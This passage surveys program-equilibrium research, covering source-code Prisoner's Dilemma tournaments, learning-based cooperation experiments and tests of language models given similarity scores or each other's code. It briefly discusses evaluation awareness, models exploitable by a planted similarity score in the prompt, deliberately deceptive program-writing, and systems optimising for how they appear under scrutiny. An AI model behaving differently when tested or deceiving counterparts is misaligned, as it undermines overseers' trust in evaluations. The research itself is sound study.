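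Random errors do more damage because they accumulate along the chain of simulations. Suppose a program has a 1% chance of misreading the result of each run, mistaking cooperation for defection or the reverse. With ε = 0.05, the chain averages 20 runs, and two ε-grounded FairBots cooperate only about 86% of the time and get about 2.72 each. They are also no longer in equilibrium, since a player who switched to CooperateBot would end the chain at the first simulation and get 2.97. Raising ε to 0.5 would restore cooperation to 99%, but DefectBot would then get about 2.5 against an ε-grounded FairBot.

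Access limited to a fixed set of tests is worse still. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player can then change the program's behaviour on every other input without being detected. They compare this to evaluation awareness in AI systems, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may therefore behave differently.

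## Learning programs and tournaments (2013–2026)

In the program equilibria described so far, someone chose the programs and then proved that neither player gains by switching. Players would still have to find such programs themselves. Tournaments show what programs people submit when they don't know what others will write. Training experiments replace the people with a learning algorithm that adjusts a program to raise its payoff.

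### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, Alex Mennen, who later wrote *Modal combat*, ran a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong. *Prisoner's dilemma with visible source code* gives the rules. Each entrant submitted a function in the language Scheme, which received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to answer. Every program played every other program once but did not play itself. A program that crashed or ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if it had faced a defector, so failing to answer was never better than defecting. The winner received half a bitcoin.

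In the discussion before the deadline, one participant proposed the ε-grounded FairBot under the name "MimicBot", five years before Oesterheld's paper. Another warned against relying on Löb's theorem, because an entry would need a theorem prover that could prove things about itself and about the other entry's prover.

A third proposal relaxed the copy-only rule. A program would cooperate if the first 117 characters of the opponent's text matched its own, and otherwise follow any strategy its author liked. This is safe only if nothing later in the text can change what the first 117 characters do.

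There were 21 entries. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored the opponent's code and chose at random, and the winner was biased towards defection. Always defecting guaranteed at least 20 points, one from each opponent.

Luck had a large effect on these scores. Three entries that always cooperated got 24, 26 and 28 points, although they acted identically. One participant later reran the tournament 100 times and averaged the results, which changed the rankings. The table shows some of the entries.

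| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBots, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Mimicked its opponent if the opponent passed a further check | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Chose at random, mostly defecting | 39 | 34.95 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random, half and half | 36 | 32.48 |
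| rpglover64 | Chose at random, half and half | 38 | 32.03 |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperated | 24 | 26.12 |

The two programs that did best on average examined their opponents but rarely cooperated. Selbram's program defected against everyone in the original run. Selbram had expected many more mimics and much more mutual cooperation.

Quinn's program waited nine seconds to penalize programs that simulate their opponents. An opponent that ran it twice would exceed the ten-second limit and get 0 instead of the 1 from mutual defection. The wait did not raise Quinn's own payoff, but lowering a rival's score helps in a tournament. The usual definition of equilibrium assumes that players care only about their own payoffs, so a contest with one prize is a somewhat different game.

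Programming errors also affected the results. One entrant wrote a variation on PrudentBot that crashed whenever it simulated a program that itself used Scheme's command for running code. The entrant had also removed the test for opponents that cooperate with DefectBot, fearing the test would provoke other programs, and so missed the chance to exploit the three CooperateBots.

Another entrant announced before the deadline that their program would cooperate only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, but the program they submitted defected against exactly those programs. The announcement could mislead people who were still writing their programs, though a program that read the submitted code would not depend on it.

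### Simulation as a built-in function

*Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament* introduced a second tournament on the same forum. The organiser supplied a function for simulating the opponent, with a time limit, so entrants did not have to build their own. Each match now lasted 100 rounds. In each round, players scored 3 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected, while a lone defector scored 5 and a lone cooperator 0. After all the programs had played each other, the lowest scorers dropped out and the rest played again.

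Eleven programs took part, and the organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times. CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot shared first place in 963 runs, and CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared it in another five. TatForTit won the remaining 32. DefectBot never survived the first elimination.

The successful programs used similar strategies. They simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. Each simulation concerned a later round than the one before, so the simulations stopped at the last round.

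Simulation is useful here because tit for tat can be exploited in the last round of a game of known length, when no punishment can follow. An opponent that cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects gets 99 × 3 + 5 = 302 points instead of 300. CheeseBot's author described a simple remedy, a program that defects for the rest of the match after any defection. In round 98, it also simulates the last two rounds, and defects from then on if the opponent would defect in either. An opponent planning a late defection then gets at most 97 × 3 + 3 = 294 points. Two copies of the program cooperate throughout and are in equilibrium.

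TatForTit won its 32 runs by lowering its rivals' scores by more than its own. It never scored more in a match than it would have by cooperating throughout. In the round with three programs left, it defected against CheeseBot in round 98 and finished that match with 298 points to CheeseBot's 293. It defected against DavidMonRoBot in round 99 and finished with 300 to 295. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot each scored 300 against each other. The totals were 598 for TatForTit, 595 for DavidMonRoBot and 593 for CheeseBot, so CheeseBot dropped out, and TatForTit then beat DavidMonRoBot.

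Entrants reached cooperation far more reliably than in 2013, but the built-in simulator is only one possible reason. Each match was a repeated game, where ordinary punishment sustains cooperation in the early rounds even without a simulator, and only the end resembles a one-round game.

A later contest, on the prediction site Manifold, again used programs that read each other's code. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Filan recalls that many entrants cooperated if the opponent's text contained a particular string meaning "I will cooperate with you", and otherwise defected. He thought that this did not quite make sense on reflection, but that such tricks can be better than nothing when a program has little computing time. A program can contain the string and still defect, a weakness that Howard's copy-only program avoids.

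### Why selfish learning starts with defection

The simplest way to train two programs is to keep one fixed while a learning algorithm changes the other to raise its payoff, then swap their roles and repeat. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* calls this alternating best response learning. If the learning is exact and the programs stop changing, they are in equilibrium, at least with respect to small changes in either program.

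Learning of this kind has a bootstrapping problem. A program that cooperates with similar programs and defects against different ones is the best reply to its own copy. But when neither program responds to similarity yet, any program that defects is a best reply, so neither player gains by taking the first step towards conditional cooperation. A random starting program is also very unlikely to use the difference signal correctly.

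Oesterheld and colleagues knew of only one earlier published work on machine learning in program games, by Hutter (2020). As they describe it, Hutter gave the programs the simulation-based structure of Oesterheld's πBots and left only a few parameters to learn in simple games. Best response learning still failed to find the cooperative equilibria.

Hutter got mutual cooperation from two methods in which a player anticipates the other's learning, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) and SOS. An ordinary learner calculates how a change to its program would affect its payoff against the opponent's current program. A LOLA learner also calculates how the change would alter the opponent's next learning step, so it can favour a change that brings no immediate gain but makes cooperation more rewarding for the opponent.

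### A Prisoner's Dilemma for neural networks

Learning two numerical thresholds is easier than learning a complicated action, so Oesterheld and colleagues designed a high-dimensional Prisoner's Dilemma in which each action is a function that takes ten numbers and returns three. They randomly generated one function for "cooperate" and one for "defect", and each player's network chose a function of its own.

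A player loses points in proportion to how far its function is from "defect", with a loss of 1 point for the "cooperate" function. It also loses points in proportion to how far the other player's function is from "cooperate", with a loss of G = 5 points if that function is "defect". Mutual cooperation therefore gives each player −1 and mutual defection −5. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets −6 and the defector 0. Adding 6 to every payoff gives the familiar table with G = 5.

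Each network also received a difference signal, which was the average distance between the two networks' outputs on a set of test inputs, plus noise of at most 0.1. Each network had about 9,000 parameters, and a complete run took about three hours on a laptop.

In 26 runs from random starting networks, alternating best response learning never produced cooperation. The average payoff was −5.257, slightly worse than mutual defection. Payoffs can fall below mutual defection because a network can choose a function even further from "cooperate" than "defect" is. Only two runs gave either player more than −5, and in both the other player got less.

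### Pretraining against copies and random programs

Oesterheld and colleagues then pretrained each network before it played the other. Each learned to maximise the sum of two payoffs, one against its own copy and one against randomly generated networks. Against a copy, the measured difference is 0 and the network does best by cooperating. A random network does not reward cooperation, so the best reply to it is to defect. They call this method CCDR, for "Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random". It took 100 learning steps, or about 30 seconds per network.

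In all 28 runs, pretraining produced the intended kind of program, a network that cooperated at low readings and moved gradually towards defection as the reading rose. The researchers then trained each pair by alternating best responses, as before.

| | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 26 | 28 |
| Runs ending in partial cooperation | 0 | 26 |
| Average payoff over all runs | −5.257 | −2.77 |
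| Standard deviation | 0.198 | 1.19 |

The average of −2.77 is a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. Some of the 26 successes were small, and in the worst case a player got −4.854, barely better than mutual defection. The two players' final payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, which is consistent with the theorem that, under a natural measure of difference, the best equilibria give both players the same payoff.

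The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but quickly lost much of that cooperation in the second phase, when each began to maximise its payoff against the other. Pretraining rewards cooperating with an exact copy and defecting against a random opponent, neither of which requires the right response to an opponent that has changed slightly. If a network's cooperation falls too slowly as the difference grows, its opponent gains by defecting a little more. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that this is one way the method can fail.

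The partially cooperative pairs seem to be stable against small changes. The researchers altered each final network at random 10,000 times and checked whether its payoff rose. No alteration raised the payoff in any of the successful runs except one, where three did. Before the second phase, almost half of the alterations did.

Neither this test nor the training includes a program written to exploit its opponent. The opponents in pretraining are random, so a network can learn to distinguish copies from random networks without learning to distinguish a cooperative program from a competent defector. In the second phase the opponent is selfish, but it changes in small steps. The signal also compares the networks on the same inputs that determine their payoffs, so neither network could cooperate on the tested inputs and defect on others.

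### Less reliable results with LOLA

LOLA can find similarity-based cooperation without pretraining, but not reliably. Oesterheld and colleagues tried 128 settings with five random starts each. At six settings, both players ended the LOLA phase with more than the mutual-defection payoff in at least three of the five runs. The researchers repeated each of these six settings 20 times. The best setting succeeded in 12 runs, with an average payoff of about −3.6 in those runs, but in seven of them cooperation did not last through the final 5,000 steps.

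They also tested whether cooperation would survive a period of ordinary best response learning. Only two settings passed the first screening, and they succeeded in 13 and 12 of 20 further runs, with average payoffs of about −4.3 in those runs. Pretraining succeeded in 26 of 28 runs and had a better average payoff, even with its failures included.

Part of the difficulty is that LOLA can unlearn what it has learned. Payoffs often changed sharply from one step to the next, so whether a run counted as a success could depend on when it stopped. Hutter got more consistent results with programs that had a ready-made structure and only a few parameters, which left much less to learn.

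### When the response is built in

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, avoid the bootstrapping problem by fixing how the programs respond to each other. Each player chooses only a number between −5 and 5. If the players choose x₁ and x₂, their programs cooperate with probabilities

σ(x₁ + γx₂) and σ(x₂ + γx₁),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ measures how strongly a program responds to the other player's number compared with its own player's. If γ is 0, the programs ignore each other.

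Each player then adjusts its number by selfish gradient ascent, repeatedly taking a small step in whichever direction raises its own payoff. Suppose both numbers are equal, so that both programs cooperate with the same probability p.

1. Player 1 raises x₁ by a small amount δ. The slope of σ is p(1 − p), so Player 1's program cooperates more often by p(1 − p)δ. Each unit of cooperation costs Player 1 one point.
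2. Player 2's program responds to the same change γ times as strongly, and cooperates more often by γp(1 − p)δ. Each unit of this gives Player 1 G points.
3. The net gain is (γG − 1)p(1 − p)δ, which is positive if γ is greater than 1/G.

In the running example, selfish learning that starts from equal numbers therefore leads to cooperation when the coupling is above 1/3 and to defection when it is below. The threshold is the same for every p because each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff.

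Todorov and colleagues derive a formula for the threshold in symmetric games with two actions. They mostly use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4. With those payoffs the threshold does depend on p, rising from 1/4 near full defection to 3/7 when both programs cooperate half the time and 2/3 near full cooperation. They tested the formula in four games, using 100 values of γ and 20 random starts close to zero for each value. Average cooperation passed one-half very near the predicted threshold.

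### Cooperation that learning reaches but cannot defend

Both players can learn to choose the highest number, 5, even when that pair is not an equilibrium, because gradient ascent only detects gains from small steps. Todorov and colleagues therefore hold one player's number at 5 and calculate the other's payoff for every possible choice. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the pair passes this test with γ = 1.5 but fails with γ = 0.7, where a player can gain about 1 point by switching to a much lower number.

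The same test with the payoffs of the running example gives these results.

| Coupling γ | Direction of learning from equal numbers | Best payoff from switching away from 5 | Other player's payoff after that switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Defection | 3.93 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | Cooperation | 3.33 | 1.07 |
| 1.5 | Cooperation | No gain | – |

With γ = 0.7, two learners that reach 5 stay there, with payoffs of almost exactly 3, because a learner that lowers its number slightly does worse. But a player that jumps to about −4.3 cooperates only 32% of the time, while the other program still cooperates 88% of the time. Both players using 5 is an equilibrium only when the coupling is at least about 0.84, well above the 1/3 at which learning turns towards cooperation. Between those two values, learners cooperate with each other, but an opponent that searches more widely can exploit them.

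Even at γ = 1.5, the equilibrium depends on what players may submit. A player who chooses −5 against an opponent's 5 still cooperates 92% of the time, because the formula gives the opponent's number more weight than the player's own. No player can submit DefectBot. If a player could report 5 and defect anyway, the other program would cooperate and the defector would receive a payoff of 4.

Todorov and colleagues also let the programs learn how to respond. They replaced x₁ + γx₂ with αx₁ + βx₂ plus the output of a small neural network, which they designed to have no effect on the slope when both numbers are 0. The ratio β/α then takes the place of γ. When they fixed this ratio at 1.5, the players learned to cooperate as before. When they trained α and β too, the players again reached high payoffs starting from α = 1 and β = 1.5, but not reliably starting from 0 and 0. The bootstrapping problem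 returns in that case because a player has no reason to cooperate until the other program responds to its number.

The experiment's description suggests that each player trained its own α and β, while the other program read only the player's number. A player could therefore keep a high number, make β strongly negative and defect without the other program responding. The runs that began with a high ratio probably avoided this because changing β has almost no effect once a program nearly always cooperates, and because α and β learned at a twentieth of the speed of the players' numbers. Someone writing the program by hand could make the change immediately and get a payoff of 4.

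## Language models given similarity scores or each other's code (2025–2026)

Language models can take part in program games without being trained for them. They can read a sentence about how similar the other player is, read and write code, and interpret a strategy written in plain English, and researchers have tested all three abilities.

### Cooperation at different similarity scores

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told each of nine language models how similar it was to its opponent in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0. These are the payoffs of the running example with G = 2 instead of 3.

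The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They also gave it a percentage for how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions when facing the same strategic problem, and said that the other agent had the same information. The model answered with a probability for each action. The researchers raised the similarity score from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps and collected ten answers at each step, so a measured cooperation rate of 70% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

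| Model | Response to a rising similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Gradual change from full defection to full cooperation |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Abrupt change from full defection to full cooperation |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Change from full defection to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peak of 70% cooperation at a score of 80%, falling to none above it |
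| GPT 5.4 mini | Defection at every score |
| GPT-4o | Near-random choices at every score, with slightly more cooperation at high ones |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Merely mentioning a score had some effect on Gemini, Grok and Qwen, which sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

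Another language model searched the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. The models' own payoff was an important consideration at every similarity score, while the players' total payoff rarely came up. The share of answers using the argument that similar reasoners would reach the same decision rose with the score, reaching up to 96%. The models that cooperated therefore seem to have done so because they expected to earn more points that way.

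The same premise can also lead to defection. In one response at a similarity score of 100%, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that defection is dominant, that an identical reasoner would reach the same conclusion, and that both players would therefore defect. GPT 5.4 mini argued similarly.

### What the models took the score to mean

Many responses treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. How high the score must be to justify cooperation then depends on what the other player is assumed to do otherwise.

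Most often, the models assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. At a similarity score of b, cooperating then gives 2b points on average and defecting gives 1, so cooperating is better above 50%. A few responses assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice, which makes cooperating better only above 75%. One of these, from Claude at a score of 80%, compared 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points for cooperating with 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting.

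The models also responded to the payoffs. When Kundu and colleagues raised G to 5 and then to 10, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once the similarity score reached 10% to 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no real difference, as expected, since it leaves the ratio of benefit to cost unchanged. With more reasoning effort, Gemini switched abruptly to cooperating at a score of about 50%.

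Some models behaved differently when the prompt expressed the same score as a difference instead of a similarity, such as "30% different" instead of "70% similar". With the difference wording, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only at 0% different. Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini hardly changed their behavior.

Three-player games were harder. In one, each player could contribute one point, which the game multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. A contributor loses half a point overall and gives each of the others half a point. If each of the others contributes along with the player with probability b, contributing pays when b is above 1/2, the same threshold as with two players. But DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude never cooperated. Only Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60% upwards.

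### Similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues turned this reasoning into an equilibrium concept for symmetric games, called similarity equilibrium. Suppose both players follow the same strategy and one considers switching. That player assumes the other will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the original strategy. The shared strategy is a similarity equilibrium if, under this assumption, no switch raises the player's expected payoff.

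If b is 0, this is the usual Nash condition. If b is 1, the players always switch together, so the condition requires the strategy that is best for them when both use it.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold follows in a few steps:

1. If both players cooperate, each gets G.
2. Suppose Player 1 considers defecting. With probability b, Player 2 defects too and Player 1 gets 1. Otherwise, Player 1 gets G + 1. The average is 1 + (1 − b)G.
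3. Defecting does not pay if G ≥ 1 + (1 − b)G, or equivalently if b ≥ 1/G.
4. If both players defect, each gets 1. A player who switches to cooperation gets G with probability b and 0 otherwise, for an average of bG. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium only if b ≤ 1/G.

Cooperation requires b to be at least 1/3 in the running example and at least 1/2 with the experiment's payoffs, where G is 2. Mutual cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium when b is above 1/G, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below 1/G. When b equals 1/G, every shared probability of cooperating is an equilibrium.

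Some games have no similarity equilibrium for certain values of b. In one example, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and the cheaper one takes customers from the other. This game has no equilibrium when b is between 2/5 and 1/2. The lowest price is not an equilibrium because a joint move to the highest would raise profits, and no other price is an equilibrium because undercutting it would raise profits.

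### Choosing an action or choosing a program

The condition b ≥ 1/G is equivalent to the earlier limit for two ε-grounded FairBots, ε ≤ 1 − 1/G. If one FairBot switches to defection, the other follows with probability 1 − ε, so b = 1 − ε.

An ε-grounded FairBot or a threshold program acts differently if the other player submits a different program. But a language model in Kundu and colleagues' experiment chooses its action after receiving its similarity score, so defecting does not change the score or what the other model has been told.

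A causal decision theorist, who judges an action only by what it brings about, would defect at every score, since defection is dominant. Two models that reason alike will probably act alike, but on this view neither can influence the other by cooperating. Evidential decision theory instead recommends the action that gives the best evidence of a good outcome. Cooperating is evidence that a similar opponent will cooperate too, even if it has no effect on that opponent.

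Kundu and colleagues accept that their concept requires some evidential reasoning. They offer it mainly as a description of how language models decide and do not claim to settle whether an ideally rational player should decide this way. They also cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to have more favourable attitudes towards evidential decision theory.

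As with threshold programs, the causal objection no longer holds if a developer chooses the model before anyone measures the similarity, provided the measurement would detect a switch to a model that defects. A test of personality or mathematics might not detect that switch.

### Scores based on coin tosses

A similarity score should affect a model's decision only if it carries information about how the other player will act. Kundu and colleagues tested whether five models take this into account by telling them where the score supposedly came from. The ten sources included moral dilemmas, career interests, expert-level academic questions and decisions in the same Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt described each test, gave sample questions and asked the models to think hard about how important the test was.

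Two sources were pure chance. An outside process had supposedly tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and the score measured how often the results matched.

The source of the similarity score made little difference. Cooperation began at only slightly lower scores when they were based on the game itself, decision-theory puzzles or expert-level questions than when they were based on other tests. Claude now cooperated more as the score rose, with high rates from 60% upwards, but the choice of test had little effect on its cooperation either. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score was based on coin tosses and dice. GPT 5.4 mini continued to defect.

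Only DeepSeek and Gemma largely discounted the random sources, but when the random sequences matched completely, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Kundu and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

This makes the models easy to exploit. A hostile player only needs to get a high number into the prompt, with almost any explanation of where it came from, rather than imitate a cooperative model or tamper with a careful measurement.

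### Scores from agreement and from self-assessment

The experiments so far used invented similarity scores. Kundu and colleagues also computed real ones in two ways, using 150 questions from each of four tests.

An agreement score is the percentage of questions that two models answer identically. For a self-assessed score, one model reads the other's answers, reasoning or both, and rates from 0 to 100 how similar the other's decision-making is to its own. The rating model does not see its own answers to the test, and nobody tells it that the score will be used in the game. The models see only the score when they play.

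Nearly all the scores were between 62% and 99%, the exception being agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions on which the models often gave different answers. When models read each other's reasoning on that test, they still rated each other as highly similar. Agreement scores depended mainly on the test, and self-assessed scores on which model did the rating.

The same percentage can also mean different things on different tests. Two players who answer at random agree on about 49% of the moral questions, which have two options, but on only 25% of the personality questions, which have four. Neither score directly measures b, the probability that the other player would join in a switch. Two models could agree on every moral question even if one of them always defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

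The table shows the average payoffs when the models played with these scores. Mutual defection would give 1 and mutual cooperation 2.

| Test behind the score | Agreement | Self-assessed from answers and reasoning | Self-assessed from answers only | Self-assessed from reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-theory puzzles | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
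| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.57 |

Kundu and colleagues report that agreement on the personality and moral tests recovered about 72% of the optimal social welfare. This is apparently the share of the possible gain over mutual defection, because payoffs of 1.71 and 1.73 are 71% and 73% of the way from the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to the full payoff of 2, but about 86% of the full payoff itself. With G = 2, this share also equals the average rate of cooperation, because each act of cooperation adds one point to the players' total.

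By this measure, the self-assessed scores recovered between 40% and 80% of the gain. They prevented the near-total defection that followed from low agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, but they did not always outperform agreement. On the personality test, self-assessment gave the best result when based on reasoning alone and the worst when based on answers alone.

The average can be high even when the models are not protected against defection. Suppose all five models played equally often and GPT 5.4 mini always defected, as it did with the invented scores. The highest possible average would then be 1.80, reached only if the other four always cooperated, even with GPT 5.4 mini. In each game against one of those four, GPT 5.4 mini would get 3 and its opponent 0.

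Kundu and colleagues compared these results with those of CoopEval, an earlier study of other ways to get language models to cooperate. Similarity scores based on agreement on personality or moral questions ranked just above letting a third party act for the players. The best self-assessed scores ranked alongside binding contracts. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different models.

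### Predicting what a program will do

Language models can also read the other player's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models predict a program's behaviour. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from an existing library, asked the models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and checked the answers by running the programs.

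Each program came in three versions: the original, one with uninformative class names and no comments, and one in which nearly all names were random strings. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models.

| Model | Original | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
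| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling every name lowered the accuracy of the best models by only a few percentage points, whereas changing a single name makes the copy-only program defect. A language model reading code therefore tolerates differences in text far better than text comparison does, though not as completely as simulation. Models were less accurate on the 85 programs that use random numbers.

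Programs could still cooperate despite errors at this rate. Suppose two programs each use a model to predict whether the other will cooperate, and the model is wrong at random 12% of the time. With the running example's payoffs, each program averages 2.76 against the other, while DefectBot averages 1.36 against either.

However, the library programs were not written to mislead a reader, and the test covered only how they treat an unconditional cooperator. A program such as FairBot has to predict how its opponent will treat FairBot itself, which is harder because the opponent may be reading FairBot's code too.

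### Models that write programs for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs for both players. Each program received the opponent's code and played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 5 points instead of 4 for a lone defector. The model then saw the opponent's latest program and the results, and wrote a new program. This happened ten times in each of ten runs.

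The researchers gave the model one of three goals: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to do so using deception where that helped. They repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins and a player loses two points whenever the opponent takes a coin of the player's own colour.

GPT-4o classified the resulting strategies. Programs written with the cooperative goal mostly defended against the opponent's previous program and sometimes copied parts of it. Programs written with the deceptive goal contained the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones that used feints more than rarely. One Coin Game program listed its possible moves, simulated a greedy reply to each and chose the move with the best resulting score.

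Players with any of the three goals generally earned most against cooperative opponents. The deceptive and purely payoff-maximising players exploited cooperative ones somewhat, but the losses were moderate, and the deceptive players did not substantially outscore their opponents.

The programs relied on reading each other's code most in the first of the ten stages and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat. Each match lasted ten rounds, so a program could respond to the opponent's earlier moves without analysing its code. The results show that language models can write programs that cooperate, but are weak evidence that reading code would produce cooperation in a single round.

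Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to model a population in which more successful goals become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations with only the cooperative goal or only the deceptive goal were both stable. In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximising goal always took over. The model included only three goals, so some other program might do better.

### Strategies written in plain language

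If a language model can summarise a program's strategy, players could submit a summary instead of the program. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tested this idea, partly because attempts to analyse code had gone badly in the 2013 tournament. Each player submits a short document describing their strategy. One player, the dictator, either shares 60 units equally with the other or takes everything. A language model reads both documents and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies. The players then swap roles.

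Having v units is worth ln(1 + v) to a player, so each additional unit adds less value. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about 5.07 times as much. When each player takes both roles once, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with G ≈ 5.07. If every unit were worth the same, sharing would only move value from one player to the other, and G would be 1.

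Glass entered nine strategies totaling about 500 words. Each played every strategy, including itself, and Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 rulings. The last column of the table shows the running example's payoffs applied to those rulings, a calculation Glass did not make.

| Strategy | When it shares | Shares given | Shares received | Average payoff if G = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | The recipient would share with it | 8 | 8 | 2.78 |
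| Cooperation coalition | The recipient is cooperative but not too generous | 3 | 7 | 3.00 |
| Chivalry | The recipient would share with an unconditional cooperator | 5 | 7 | 2.78 |
| Conditional cooperator | The recipient follows norms of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 2.56 |
| Anti-exploiter | The recipient seems cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 2.44 |
| Universalizability | Copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 2.44 |
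| Intelligence | The recipient's choices depend on its opponent in a non-trivial way | 7 | 6 | 2.22 |
| Generous | Always | 9 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Selfish | Never | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |

With Glass's payoffs, Mirror came first with 59.06 points and Cooperation coalition second with 59.01. Cooperation coalition gives five fewer shares than Mirror and receives one fewer, so it scores higher than Mirror whenever G is below 5.

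Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry never shared with a strategy that took from them. Each of the other five strategies that ever shared was exploited by at least one opponent. Anti-exploiter, for example, shares with Cooperation coalition because it seems cooperative, but Cooperation coalition takes from Anti-exploiter for being too generous.

Two strategies that both reward cooperation can also punish each other. Cooperation coalition takes from unconditional cooperators because their generosity benefits defectors. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from unconditional cooperators, so the two strategies take from each other. Each gets 1 in the running example, although both share with Mirror.

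### How the judge settles circular rules

Mirror's rule resembles FairBot's, but it doesn't determine what two Mirrors do when they play each other, because the rule allows them both to share or both to take. By contrast, it follows from Löb's theorem that two FairBots cooperate.

No theorem shows that two copies of Mirror share, but the judge ruled that they do. It explained its reasoning in a related case about whether a population of Mirrors would cooperate, where it compared Mirror to tit for tat and concluded that a strategy based on reciprocity is meant to cooperate. Glass defends this as what the author probably intended, but acknowledges that logic alone does not require it. Whether such strategies cooperate therefore depends on how the judge tends to interpret them.

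To test how much the choice of judge matters, Glass had two other models rule on the same 81 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge in 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 in 78. Safety filters blocked eight of Claude Fable 5's rulings by mistake, so Claude Opus 4.8 made those instead. The two new judges agreed with each other in about 94% of cases, and each original ruling matched the majority of the three judges.

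At least one judge disagreed in five cases, all of them borderline. One question was whether Anti-exploiter is too generous for Cooperation coalition to share with. Such disagreements can affect the ranking, because a single share is worth far more than the 0.05 points that separated first place from second.

The check varied the judge but kept the documents the same, so it does not measure how much rewording a strategy would change the rulings. None of the nine documents tried to mislead the judge. A player in this game cannot announce one strategy and follow another, because the judge carries out whatever the document says. Glass notes that outside the game, someone would have to investigate how a system really behaves, and the system might be optimising for how it appears under investigation.
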